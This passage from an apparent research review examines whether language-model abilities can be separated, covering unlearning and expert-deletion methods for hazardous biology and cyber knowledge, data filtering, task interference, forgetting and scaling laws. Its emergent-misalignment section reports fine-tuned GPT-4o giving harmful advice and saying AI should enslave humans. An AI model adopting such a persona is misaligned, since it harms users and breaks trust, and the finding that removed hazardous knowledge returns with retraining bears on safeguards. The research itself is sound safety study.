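These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's abilities are strictly inseparable. Planning a calculation and carrying it out seem closely connected, yet the edit harmed the carrying out much more than the planning. The edit also did some general harm, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they can only speculate about why arithmetic is so fragile. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate using precise mechanisms that few other tasks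 need.

### Unlearning a chosen subject

The curvature edit selects directions by how widely the model uses them, so it can't target a subject. A developer who used it to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons would also remove unrelated facts, such as the names of minor chief executives. Unlearning methods are more selective. They train a finished model further, using examples of what it should forget and usually also examples of what it should keep.

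*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared nine such methods on three open models. It measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The unmodified Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from Alibaba, scored 83.2 percent on the biology part.

The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses training to raise the loss on the hazardous text. It lowered the biology score to 25.0 percent, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 82.4 to 28.1 percent, and the model could no longer solve any of the school mathematics problems in another test. RMU, another of the nine, scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text while holding its activity on ordinary text steady. It lowered the biology score to 44.1 percent and left MMLU at 82.4, so the wider losses under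 gradient ascent do not show that hazardous biology is inseparable from everything else.

So a model can do much worse in one subject without doing worse in general, but this doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge. After 250 million tokens of routine further training, the RMU model's biology score rose back to 78.3 percent, which suggests that most of what it seemed to have forgotten was still in the weights.

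### Giving a subject its own weights

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight, and knowledge of one subject ends up mixed with knowledge of others. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed letting developers choose, during training, which part of a network learns from which data. Their method blocks some of the weight changes that backpropagation calculates for an example, depending on the example's label. Deleting one part of the network after training should then remove what that part learned.

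In their simplest demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then redraw the image from them. They let the digits 0 to 4 shape only one half of the 32 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the other half, and added a penalty that discouraged unnecessary activity. All 32 numbers together were enough to redraw every digit. A separate decoder that saw only the half for 5 to 9 could redraw those digits, but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

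The method also works when the labels are incomplete. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues directed learning about the token "California" to one entry of the vectors that pass between layers. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which nobody had labelled. They call this absorption: once part of a network has begun to specialise in a topic, what the network learns about related topics tends to be stored there too.

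In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method into a technique they call selective gradient masking. They used it to try to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on the English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology, and then applied different rules to different articles.

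| Articles | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that the article can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| A tenth of the other articles | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| The remaining articles | All | All |

The rule for biology articles keeps biology out of the general weights. The rule for a tenth of the other articles trains the model to work without the reserved weights, which the researchers set to zero once training ends. The remaining articles train the whole network normally. Absorption matters for these articles because many of them contain some biology. For example, an article about a botanist's life may be filed under biography, and one about a fishing port under geography.

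Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. As intended, the masked model was worse at predicting biology articles than either filtered model at any given level of general knowledge. It also retained more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered model. It needed about 6 percent more computation than an ordinarily trained model to reach the same general performance.

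To measure how much knowledge leaks from unlabelled text into the general weights, researchers trained a smaller model on English and Spanish children's stories, aiming to delete the Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The general weights learned only about as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, less than 1 percent as many. Leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

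The removal lasted much longer with masking than with unlearning. The masked model took 350 steps of further training to reach an ordinary model's loss on biology, the same as the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, took 50.

All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and too small to get meaningful scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. They describe the work as a proof of concept. Biology also made up nearly 4 percent of the training text, probably far more than the share of hazardous material in a commercial training set.

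### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Selective gradient masking has to start before the model has learned anything, so it can't be used on models that are already trained. Jin and colleagues developed a version called REX for finished mixture-of-experts models, where researchers can add or delete individual experts.

The researchers first find the experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text. In every layer, they add copies of eight such experts and weaken the originals. In the next round of training, hazardous text can change only the new experts, and general text can change only the old ones. Extra penalties train the router to send only hazardous tokens to the new experts. The researchers then delete the new experts and use a light round of RMU to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

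The results for Qwen3.5 and biology show how much each step contributes.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| Cleaned model with the new experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| Cleanup of the original model only | 41.6 | 81.8 |

Putting the new experts back restored nearly the whole biology score, so those experts held the knowledge. But deletion alone left the model with about two-thirds of the original model's advantage over guessing. Evidently the training had copied the knowledge into the experts without fully erasing it from the rest of the network, which still held much of it. A model can therefore store an ability both in a part that looks like a module and elsewhere.

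In another model, Intern-S2, deleting experts did have a specific effect. Removing the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen old ones lowered it only to 78.9 percent.

The abstract reports that general knowledge changes by less than 3 points, but that figure compares the model with and without its new experts. Compared with the original Qwen3.5, the final model lost 5.2 points. Much of this loss was in subjects close to the target. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 percent of the general test but account for 57 to 75 percent of the decline, depending on which of the three models is tested. Whether this counts as harming other abilities depends on where one draws the boundary of hazardous biology, which is blurred because the same facts about viruses that could help someone cause harm also help people make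 vaccines.

Some side effects were further from the target. When Jin and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from Google's Gemma 4, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4 to 53.6 percent. The score recovered to 69.9 percent after further training, so the loss was probably not permanent.

The same 250 million tokens of routine training brought the RMU model back to 78.3 percent but raised the REX version of Qwen3.5 only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent. REX held up less well on Intern-S2, where the biology score rose from 29.6 to 55.0 percent, but that was still the lowest score of any usable method.

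### Leaving text out of training

The most direct way to test whether an ability can be separated from the others is never to teach it. According to Shilov and colleagues, leading developers increasingly filter hazardous material out of their pretraining text. Deciding what to leave out is difficult. A hazardous-biology classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built in 2025 caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. Using it meant discarding more than 8 percent of the training data, most of it harmless.

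In the Wikipedia experiment, all the models trained for the same number of steps, so a model that skipped biology spent more of them on other subjects. Both filtered models became slightly better at predicting articles on culture, geography and history than the model trained on all the text. The weakly filtered model became worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment, which are closer to biology, even though it had seen all the articles on those subjects.

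Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained many filtered models as a standard for judging their own method. To compare losses across subjects, they convert each one into an amount of training:

compute ratio = computation an ordinary model needed to reach this loss / computation in its full training

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as a fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

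In one experiment, the training data were children's stories on 48 topics. A model that had seen no stories from the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on them. Most of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline, such as grammar, characters and plot structure, is also in all the other stories, so filtering out a topic removed only the part of the ability specific to that topic.

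For more technical subjects, the researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models got larger, the filtered ones fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subject, while the difference on other subjects stayed small. This is evidence against the idea that abilities are harder to separate in larger models. However, the evidence covers only text prediction, and a model can predict virology papers badly because it doesn't know the terminology.

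Roland and colleagues propose giving each sensitive subject its own small module, which the developer can switch off. They tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module off, the model closely resembled one trained without that subject, so a single training run replaced five filtered ones. The modules work inside a network whose other weights all the subjects share, although the argument for uniform competence rules out modules of this kind.

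### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The experiments on filtering mostly concern knowledge, but a case from October 2026 involves a practical skill. The Chinese company Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do.

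Moonshot tested the effect on tasks that involve exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model still scored almost 48 points higher than its predecessor, about five-sixths of the gain it would have made with the material left in.

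General programming skill probably accounts for much of that gain. A programmer who exploits a flaw has to understand unfamiliar code, spot where it behaves in ways its author did not intend, write more code and revise it when it fails. Repairing the flaw takes nearly the same skills, and no developer of a coding model would want to filter those out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes particularly large improvements in tasks that require repeated coding, debugging, revision and tool use.

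K3.1 Pro's skill at attacks may also have come from pretraining. Franzen calls it a post-trained version of K3, which suggests that the cuts affected only the later training. In that case the new model kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks during pretraining, and better general skills may have helped it use that knowledge. The filter may also have missed some relevant material. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to pretrain a large model without material about attacks, give it the same programming skills and repeat the tests.

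The case also leaves half of the inseparability claim untested. Removing the material made the model worse at hacking, but finding out whether it harmed anything else would require comparing the two versions on ordinary programming.

### Narrow knowledge and shared skills

Some abilities can be removed more cleanly than others. If the text stating who runs a small company is left out of training, or the directions that store that fact are removed from the model, the model can't work the fact out from grammar or logic. A skill built from general abilities is harder to remove, because training on other tasks supplies most of what it requires.

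Cloud and colleagues first trained a network to compress and redraw only half of the digits. It could also redraw the other half with little error, although they were not in its training data. All the digits consist of similar strokes, so a network trained without 7s can still learn what it needs to draw one.

This helps reconcile two results on cybersecurity that seem to conflict. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 57.6 to 28.2 percent, almost to the level of guessing, while Kimi K3.1 Pro without its attack material still solved 81 percent of the exploitation tasks. The methods, models and tests all differ. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions, while Moonshot's test requires the model to make an attack work. A model might do badly on questions about attack techniques and still find a flaw by reading the code. Jin and colleagues didn't test their edited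 models on practical tasks, so nobody knows whether removing the experts would lower scores on those tasks as much.

How much the curvature edit harms an ability seems to depend more on how much that ability shares with other tasks inside the model than on whether it is a skill or factual recall. Arithmetic and logical reasoning are both skills, but the edit harmed arithmetic more than it harmed factual recall and hardly affected logical reasoning. Arithmetic apparently depends on directions that few other inputs use, whereas logical reasoning depends on directions that the model uses for most of its work.

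Inseparability is therefore much more plausible for general abilities than for specialised ones. Merullo and colleagues could erase the directions with low average curvature because most texts did not depend on them. Erasing those with high average curvature would, almost by definition, raise the loss on a wide range of texts. A developer can remove much of a model's knowledge of virology and keep its ability to reason logically. The reverse would be far harder, and none of these experiments attempted it.

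## How learning one task helps or harms another

A model's abilities become connected during training because every example adjusts weights that other tasks also use. An adjustment for one task can help another, harm it or make no difference, and a short calculation shows which to expect.

### The gradient rule

The gradient of a task's loss is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. To lower the loss on task A, the training program moves the weights a small step against A's gradient:

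change in weights = −η × (gradient of A)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. For a small enough step, the loss on any other task B changes by about the dot product of B's gradient with the change in weights. Combining the two gives

change in B's loss ≈ −η × (gradient of A) · (gradient of B)

If a network has two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of (1, 0) for task A, one training step on A lowers A's loss by about 0.1. The step's effect on task B's loss depends on B's gradient.

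| Gradient of B | Dot product with A's gradient | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | falls by 0.06 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | none |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | rises by 0.06 |

Both tasks use the same two weights in every row. Training on one task can therefore affect another that shares its weights, but it won't necessarily help.

In a large network, the gradients of unrelated tasks may usually be nearly perpendicular, as in the middle row. Two random directions in a space with n dimensions typically have a cosine (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) of about 1/√n in size, or roughly 0.00003 for a billion weights. Real gradients are not random, since almost any text gives a model practice in grammar and vocabulary, but the gradients of two tasks need not point in similar directions.

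The rule applies only to a single small step, because both gradients change as the weights move. A dot product or cosine for the whole network can also hide conflicts in parts of it. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of zero because they agree on the first weight and conflict on the second. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports a possible case of this in a model trained on several subjects at once. The cosine between its gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero during training, but the model later got worse at mathematics. The paper suggests that the interference may have been confined to certain parts of the network.

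### Skills built from other skills

Michaud and colleagues found that broad training helps on a puzzle about parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Each input has 64 digits, each a zero or a one, and four switches. Each switch has its own four positions among the digits. When only one switch is on, the network has to output the parity of the number of ones in that switch's positions. When all four are on, it has to output the parity of the number of ones in all 16 positions together.

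The composite task is hard because parity depends on every digit, so someone who knows 15 of the 16 can still only guess. Of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alongside the simple ones, with all five tasks in equal shares, 27 learned it, most of them within 200 million examples. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples.

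Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks work in two stages. The first layer finds the parity for each switch, and the second combines the four results, which is much easier than handling 16 digits at once. As this explanation predicts, networks with only one hidden layer did worse. Of these, 19 of 40 learned the composite task, and they took much longer. But 19 is far more than none, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way.

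The gradient rule would probably not show this benefit at the start of training. Knowing the parity of four digits gives no information about the parity of 16, so a step on a simple task should hardly change the loss on the composite one. The benefit comes later, once the network has learned the simple skills and can combine them to make progress on the composite task.

If many valuable skills depend on simpler ones like this, a general model has an advantage over a model trained on one narrow subject, because its data cover the simpler skills. But the puzzle is contrived, and Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real tasks show such strong effects. The simple tasks also did not depend on the composite task. The networks learned the simple tasks first, so for part of training they were good at those and no better than chance at the composite task.

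Skills that do not build on one another can develop almost independently, even in the same network. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the puzzle with no composite tasks. In their mathematical model, a skill's learning speed depends on how often it appears in the training data, not on the other skills. If two skills start equally weak and one appears a tenth as often, it takes ten times as long to learn. They built this independence into the model, but after they fitted one number to a network learning a single skill, the model predicted fairly well when a real network would learn each of five skills.

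### Learning only what the task requires

A network may also learn only the part of a subject that its task requires. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, tested this with an artificial game. On each turn the network receives a board with four weights placed in five slots. The total weight in the first slot determines whether the board is low, neutral or high. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low one switches it off, and a neutral one leaves it unchanged. When the mode is on, the next board is high half the time and low a quarter of the time. When it is off, those chances are reversed.

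The network's only task was to predict the next board's category, which requires the total for the first slot but not for the other four. Tsiokos fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from a network's internal activity. After training, the probe read the first slot's total correctly on 97–98 percent of new boards, up from 26–37 percent before. For the other four slots, its accuracy fell from 24–37 percent to 5–10 percent. A more flexible probe still read those totals about 38 percent of the time, so the information was still present but harder to read. In another version of the game, where the prediction could depend on any slot, all five totals became readable.

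The network's average error was at most 0.0003 bits, well below the passing mark of 0.01. Tsiokos then built test sequences that began with a high or low board and continued with up to eight neutral ones, so that the network had to remember the mode. On the worst of these, its probabilities were off by about 0.25 in total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The correct predictions for the two modes are the same distance apart, so the network did about as badly as if it had mistaken one mode for the other. A predictor that ignored the past had a smaller maximum error, 0.19.

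These failures barely affect the average because such sequences are rare. A neutral board comes up a quarter of the time, so eight in a row follow a given board about once in 65,000 times. Most other errors occurred on boards whose first total was close to the boundary between two categories.

Further training could also destroy a skill that had been perfect. Tsiokos took three networks that calculated the totals correctly for all 1,555 possible sequences of weights in a slot and trained them on the prediction task. After one update, they got 393, 5 and 518 right. With a learning rate ten times smaller, they got 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553 right. They stayed perfect when Tsiokos blocked the changes from the prediction task, so the damage came from those changes, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their direction from that of their size.

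The networks had only about 40,000 weights, and Tsiokos trained three for each condition on one family of tasks. The results clearly show that low average error can coexist with serious failures, but no one has tested whether large language models acquire partial skills in the same way.

### Competition between common and rare tasks

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) measured interference during the pretraining of language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. The researchers added artificial tasks to ordinary training text at controlled frequencies. In one task, the model sees two of 100 arbitrary tokens and must predict how they compare in a hidden order, which it has to learn from examples. Larger models learned much rarer versions of this task than smaller ones.

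The researchers traced part of the difference to forgetting between examples. When they gave models the same number of examples in larger batches with longer gaps, the models learned the task less well. Larger models retained more between batches, while ordinary text tended to overwrite what smaller models had just learned.

The gradients support the same explanation. Huang and colleagues compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the rare artificial task, using the neurons most involved in that task. For a model with 20 million weights, the cosine averaged 0.10 but varied widely between batches, which they interpret as random interference between the two. For a model with a billion weights, it was almost exactly zero. Ordinary text therefore neither helped nor harmed the task much in the larger model, and that model could accumulate progress on it.

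They also studied a simplified network with room for a limited number of features, in which different tasks need different features. The value of a feature is

value = how often the task occurs × how much error the feature removes on that task

Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the examples and a rare one 5 percent. On each task, the first feature removes 1 unit of error, the second 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on. The common task's fourth feature reduces average error by 0.95/16, or about 0.059, and its fifth by 0.038. The rare task's first feature reduces it by 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore uses them all on the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, however long it trains. If it has room for a fifth, it uses that one on the rare task.

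Larger models may improve at many tasks at once because they have room for more tasks, which then interfere with each other less. This explanation has little to do with tasks helping one another. Huang and colleagues present it as one of several, and they tested only a few artificial tasks on models far smaller than today's largest.

### Transfer and crowding between languages

Languages are a good test of transfer in ordinary text, because researchers can choose which ones a model sees. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training experiments. To find out whether a source language helps a target language, they first trained a model on 42 billion tokens of the target alone and recorded its loss. They then trained another model on both languages in equal shares and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss on the target:

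transfer score = (84 billion − tokens needed) / 42 billion

At 84 billion tokens, the bilingual model has trained on as much target-language text as the first model, so a score of zero means that the source language neither helped nor harmed. A model that needs 63 billion tokens scores 0.5, and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5.

Longpre and colleagues studied how training on one language affects performance in another, measuring 80 language pairs directly and estimating the rest from other training runs. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, and English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 languages. But interference was common, and the average score was negative, at −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts.

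One language can also help another without getting the same help in return. Across all pairs, the scores in the two directions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.11. The scores can differ by direction even though the dot product in the gradient rule is the same whichever task comes first. The rule covers one step from one set of weights, while the scores reflect billions of tokens of training. The scores also measure benefit in tokens of the target language, and the same drop in loss can take many more tokens in one language than in another.

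Longpre and colleagues then varied the number of languages, K, and fitted a formula for the loss on each:

loss = minimum + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens per language, and the other letters are fitted constants. The positive exponent on K in the second term means that additional languages leave less of the network's capacity for each one. The negative exponent in the last term means that each language needs slightly less text of its own because the model also learns from the others. To cover four times as many languages with no loss in quality, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is about 32 percent less text per language. Adding languages therefore both helps and harms the existing ones, and the balance depends on the size of the model.

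The crowding is not always noticeable. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 3 billion weights on 25 to 400 languages and kept the amount of English fixed at 40 billion tokens. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the researchers gave rare languages a larger share, the loss rose slightly, from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400. These results are compatible with those of Longpre and colleagues, who gave every language an equal share. In natural proportions, the last few hundred languages presumably add very little text.

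Foroutan and colleagues also show that apparent interference can be a shortage of data. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, raising the share of English above about half increased the loss on other languages, because English displaced text in those languages. When the researchers instead kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English, the loss on those languages hardly rose, even when English made up 60 percent of the total. A model can therefore be worse at one task because developers used more of a limited training run on another, even if the two tasks do not conflict in the weights.

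### Forgetting during later training

When Foroutan and colleagues introduced new languages partway through training, the loss on the earlier ones rose for a while and then recovered. Researchers have known since the 1980s about catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new material loses what it learned before. Post-training could therefore cause a model to lose some of what it learned in pretraining.

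Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined almost 30 cases of such later training, question by question. An average score can hide a great deal of change. If a model gets 80 percent of questions right before and after training, it may have kept all the same answers, or it may have lost a tenth of them and gained as many others. Some changes are only luck on multiple-choice questions, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the number expected from guessing. With k options per question, the share of answers that should turn from right to wrong by chance is

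chance losses = (share wrong before / (k − 1)) × share wrong after

With four options and 80 percent accuracy both times, this is (0.2 / 3) × 0.2, or about 1.3 percent of questions. In the example, a tenth of the right answers is 8 percent of all questions. Subtracting the 1.3 percent leaves about 6.7 percent that would count as real forgetting.

Training models to follow instructions or to reason typically brought moderate or large gains in mathematics, and reasoning training also brought such gains in logic. The same training caused some forgetting, which was mostly low to moderate and less severe than earlier research had suggested. Forgetting was higher for questions about culture and general knowledge, and generally lower in larger models.

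Some of these losses occurred because the models didn't answer in the required form. A model specialised in code might answer a question about who was president of the United States and then continue with program code, which made its answer hard to score. Some of the gains likewise probably came from better use of what the model already knew. The models had at most 32 billion weights, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

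How much two tasks overlap inside the model also seems to matter, and overlap can harm as well as help. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that training a model on one task generally made it worse at a very different one, as with judging sentiment and translation. The decline tended to be larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same components.

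Even when a model can no longer recall a fact, the fact may still be in its weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on biographies of new people whose details resembled those in B. Recall of A collapsed almost at once. It partly recovered as training on the new people continued, although the network never saw A again. It then declined slowly and did not recover again.

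Palit and colleagues reproduced this in a simpler network, where they could trace the cause. All the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, so the quickest way to lower the loss is to make that whole part more likely. The network represents different people in partly similar ways, so this shift also affects the people in A and pushes their answers, which lie elsewhere in the vocabulary, below the new ones. At the low point, the network still ranked the correct answer first among the answers that had been pushed down for most people in A. Once the network has learned the new people individually, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, and training reverses it. But small changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the later decline.

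The explanation also held in larger networks. Subtracting the common shift prevented the collapse in a transformer trained on the biographies, and removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, recall of both sets declined gradually rather than collapsing. So the same amount of new training can temporarily hide old knowledge or gradually erase it, depending on its content.

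### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly, not just its abilities. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*. It also gave misaligned answers, such as harmful or violent advice, to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code. Asked a philosophical question, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

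Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. GPT-4o is now an old model, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, even when training adjusts only a tiny set of added weights.

According to the gradient rule, the changes that make a model write harmful code must also make harmful answers elsewhere more likely. Researchers disagree about why, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reviews several proposals. Some researchers have found that narrow training strengthens internal features that seem to represent a misaligned persona. Others argue that a model learns to behave badly in general more easily than in only one kind of task.

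This is probably the best evidence for the intuition that one part of a model's behaviour cannot change without the rest. But the effect was far from uniform. The model misbehaved four times as often on code as on the other questions, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect also varied among the unrelated questions. The model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training partly predicted which answers would become misaligned. The training shifted this activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions, which fits the idea that both draw on shared directions.

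The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which scores for the same answers changed substantially with a different judge or threshold. The usual measure doesn't distinguish misaligned answers from those of a model that has simply become less capable.

### A theory of uneven optimisation

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) tries to explain uneven competence with a general theory. Its starting point is sound. It applies the gradient rule to a model's score on each ability instead of its loss, so training one ability helps another if their gradients point in similar directions and harms it if they point in opposing directions.

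They then treat the pressure that training puts on different abilities as a limited budget. The push on an ability is the size of the dot product between its gradient and the gradient of the training loss, and

share of an ability = push on that ability / total push on all abilities

The shares add up to one by definition, so a fall in one ability's share is not evidence that abilities compete. Suppose training pushes on two abilities with a strength of 2 each, and the push on the first then rises to 6. The second ability's share falls from 50 to 25 percent, although it still improves as fast as before. Shu and Wei have to assume that gains stay within fixed limits relative to the shares to get a real trade-off.

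Shu and Wei's main theorem states that concentrated pressure must lead to uneven gains, but the proof has a gap. It only establishes a minimum gain for each ability, which does not determine how far apart the gains are. Suppose one ability receives 1 unit of pressure and another receives 3, and that a unit can add from 1 to 3 points at different stages of training. The first ability may gain 3 points from its single unit while the second gains 1 point from each of its 3 units, so the gains are equal despite the uneven pressure. The theorem would hold if a unit of pressure always added about the same number of points, but Shu and Wei do not assume this.

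The theory predicts that the distribution of pressure early in training should be a better guide than model size to how uneven a model becomes. It also predicts that adding training objectives for neglected abilities should revive those abilities. Shu and Wei have not tested these predictions on real training runs, and the results would depend on how researchers divide a model's competence into abilities. They also acknowledge that measuring gains step by step may miss skills that form late or build on other skills. The composite parity task is an example, because training on the simple tasks would at first seem to contribute nothing to it.

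## What a smoothly falling average loss hides

The third premise of the argument for uniform competence is that error falls smoothly as models grow, and researchers have confirmed this over a huge range of model sizes. But this error is an average over a lot of varied text, so it can fall steadily while individual abilities jump, stall or disappear.

### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes and compared their losses. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lay close to a straight line, which is how a power law looks on such a graph. For models with plenty of training text, they found

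loss = (constant / N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Each doubling therefore removes about 5 percent of the loss, whether the model is small or large.

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that covers size and data together:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the average loss per token.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens.
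- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and a describe how the error due to limited size shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for the error due to limited data.

Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a size term of 0.08 and a data term of 0.16, which add to E for a loss of about 1.94. For a model with ten times the weights and ten times the text, which would need about a hundred times the computation, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.81.

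Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the laws as fundamentally about how to divide computation between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra computation to enlarge the model, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion. The constants are also less certain than they look. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the published data in 2024, they got an E of about 1.82 and a much larger B.

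Both groups measured the average loss on unseen text that resembled their models' training text. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on other collections, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss there fell in step with the loss on the training distribution, with a roughly constant gap between them. This is good evidence that the models improved on all of these kinds of text together. But each collection mixed many subjects, so the results are weak evidence about any single skill.

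### A weighted sum over kinds of text

Suppose we sort the tokens of a test collection into kinds, such as dialogue, chemistry and computer code. If kind j makes up a share w of the tokens and the model's average loss on it is L, the total is

average loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

Nam and colleagues write the loss in the same way in their model of the parity puzzle, with one term for each skill.

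Now suppose that one skill governs 0.1 percent of the tokens, and that a new model's loss on them falls from 5 to 1. The typical probability of the right token rises from 0.7 percent to 37 percent, so a model that was nearly always wrong is now often right. The average loss falls by

0.001 × (5 − 1) = 0.004

For a model like Chinchilla, that is 0.2 percent of the total loss. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, about 15 percent more weights would lower the loss by the same amount. Nobody could tell from the curve whether the model had acquired a new skill or become very slightly better at everything.

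A decline in ability is just as easy to miss. If the loss on the same skill rises from 1 to 5 while the loss on all other tokens falls by 0.01, the average still falls by about 0.006, so the graph shows only an improvement.

The average also cannot show whether a model is equally good at different things. A model with losses of 1 and 3 on two equally common kinds of text has the same average as a model with a loss of 2 on both. Separate losses for each kind of text wouldn't show this either, because some text is inherently easier to predict. Code is full of repeated names and fixed punctuation, so its unavoidable loss is lower than that of news articles. A model with a loss of 0.9 on code and 1.9 on news articles therefore isn't necessarily better at programming than at journalism.

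Some tokens also affect the average more than others. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss of several Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, especially in larger models, but they contributed little to the average. Most of it came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, meaning the models gave the right token a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. Much of the average loss therefore reflects text the models predict badly, and some of that text may be close to unpredictable, like the names in the example of the invented capitals.

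### How separate jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why the loss follows a power law. They suppose that what a model can learn comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a small skill such as continuing a numbered list. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and each prediction depends on at most one.

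Number the skills from the most to the least common. The model assumes that skill k is useful on a share of the tokens equal to

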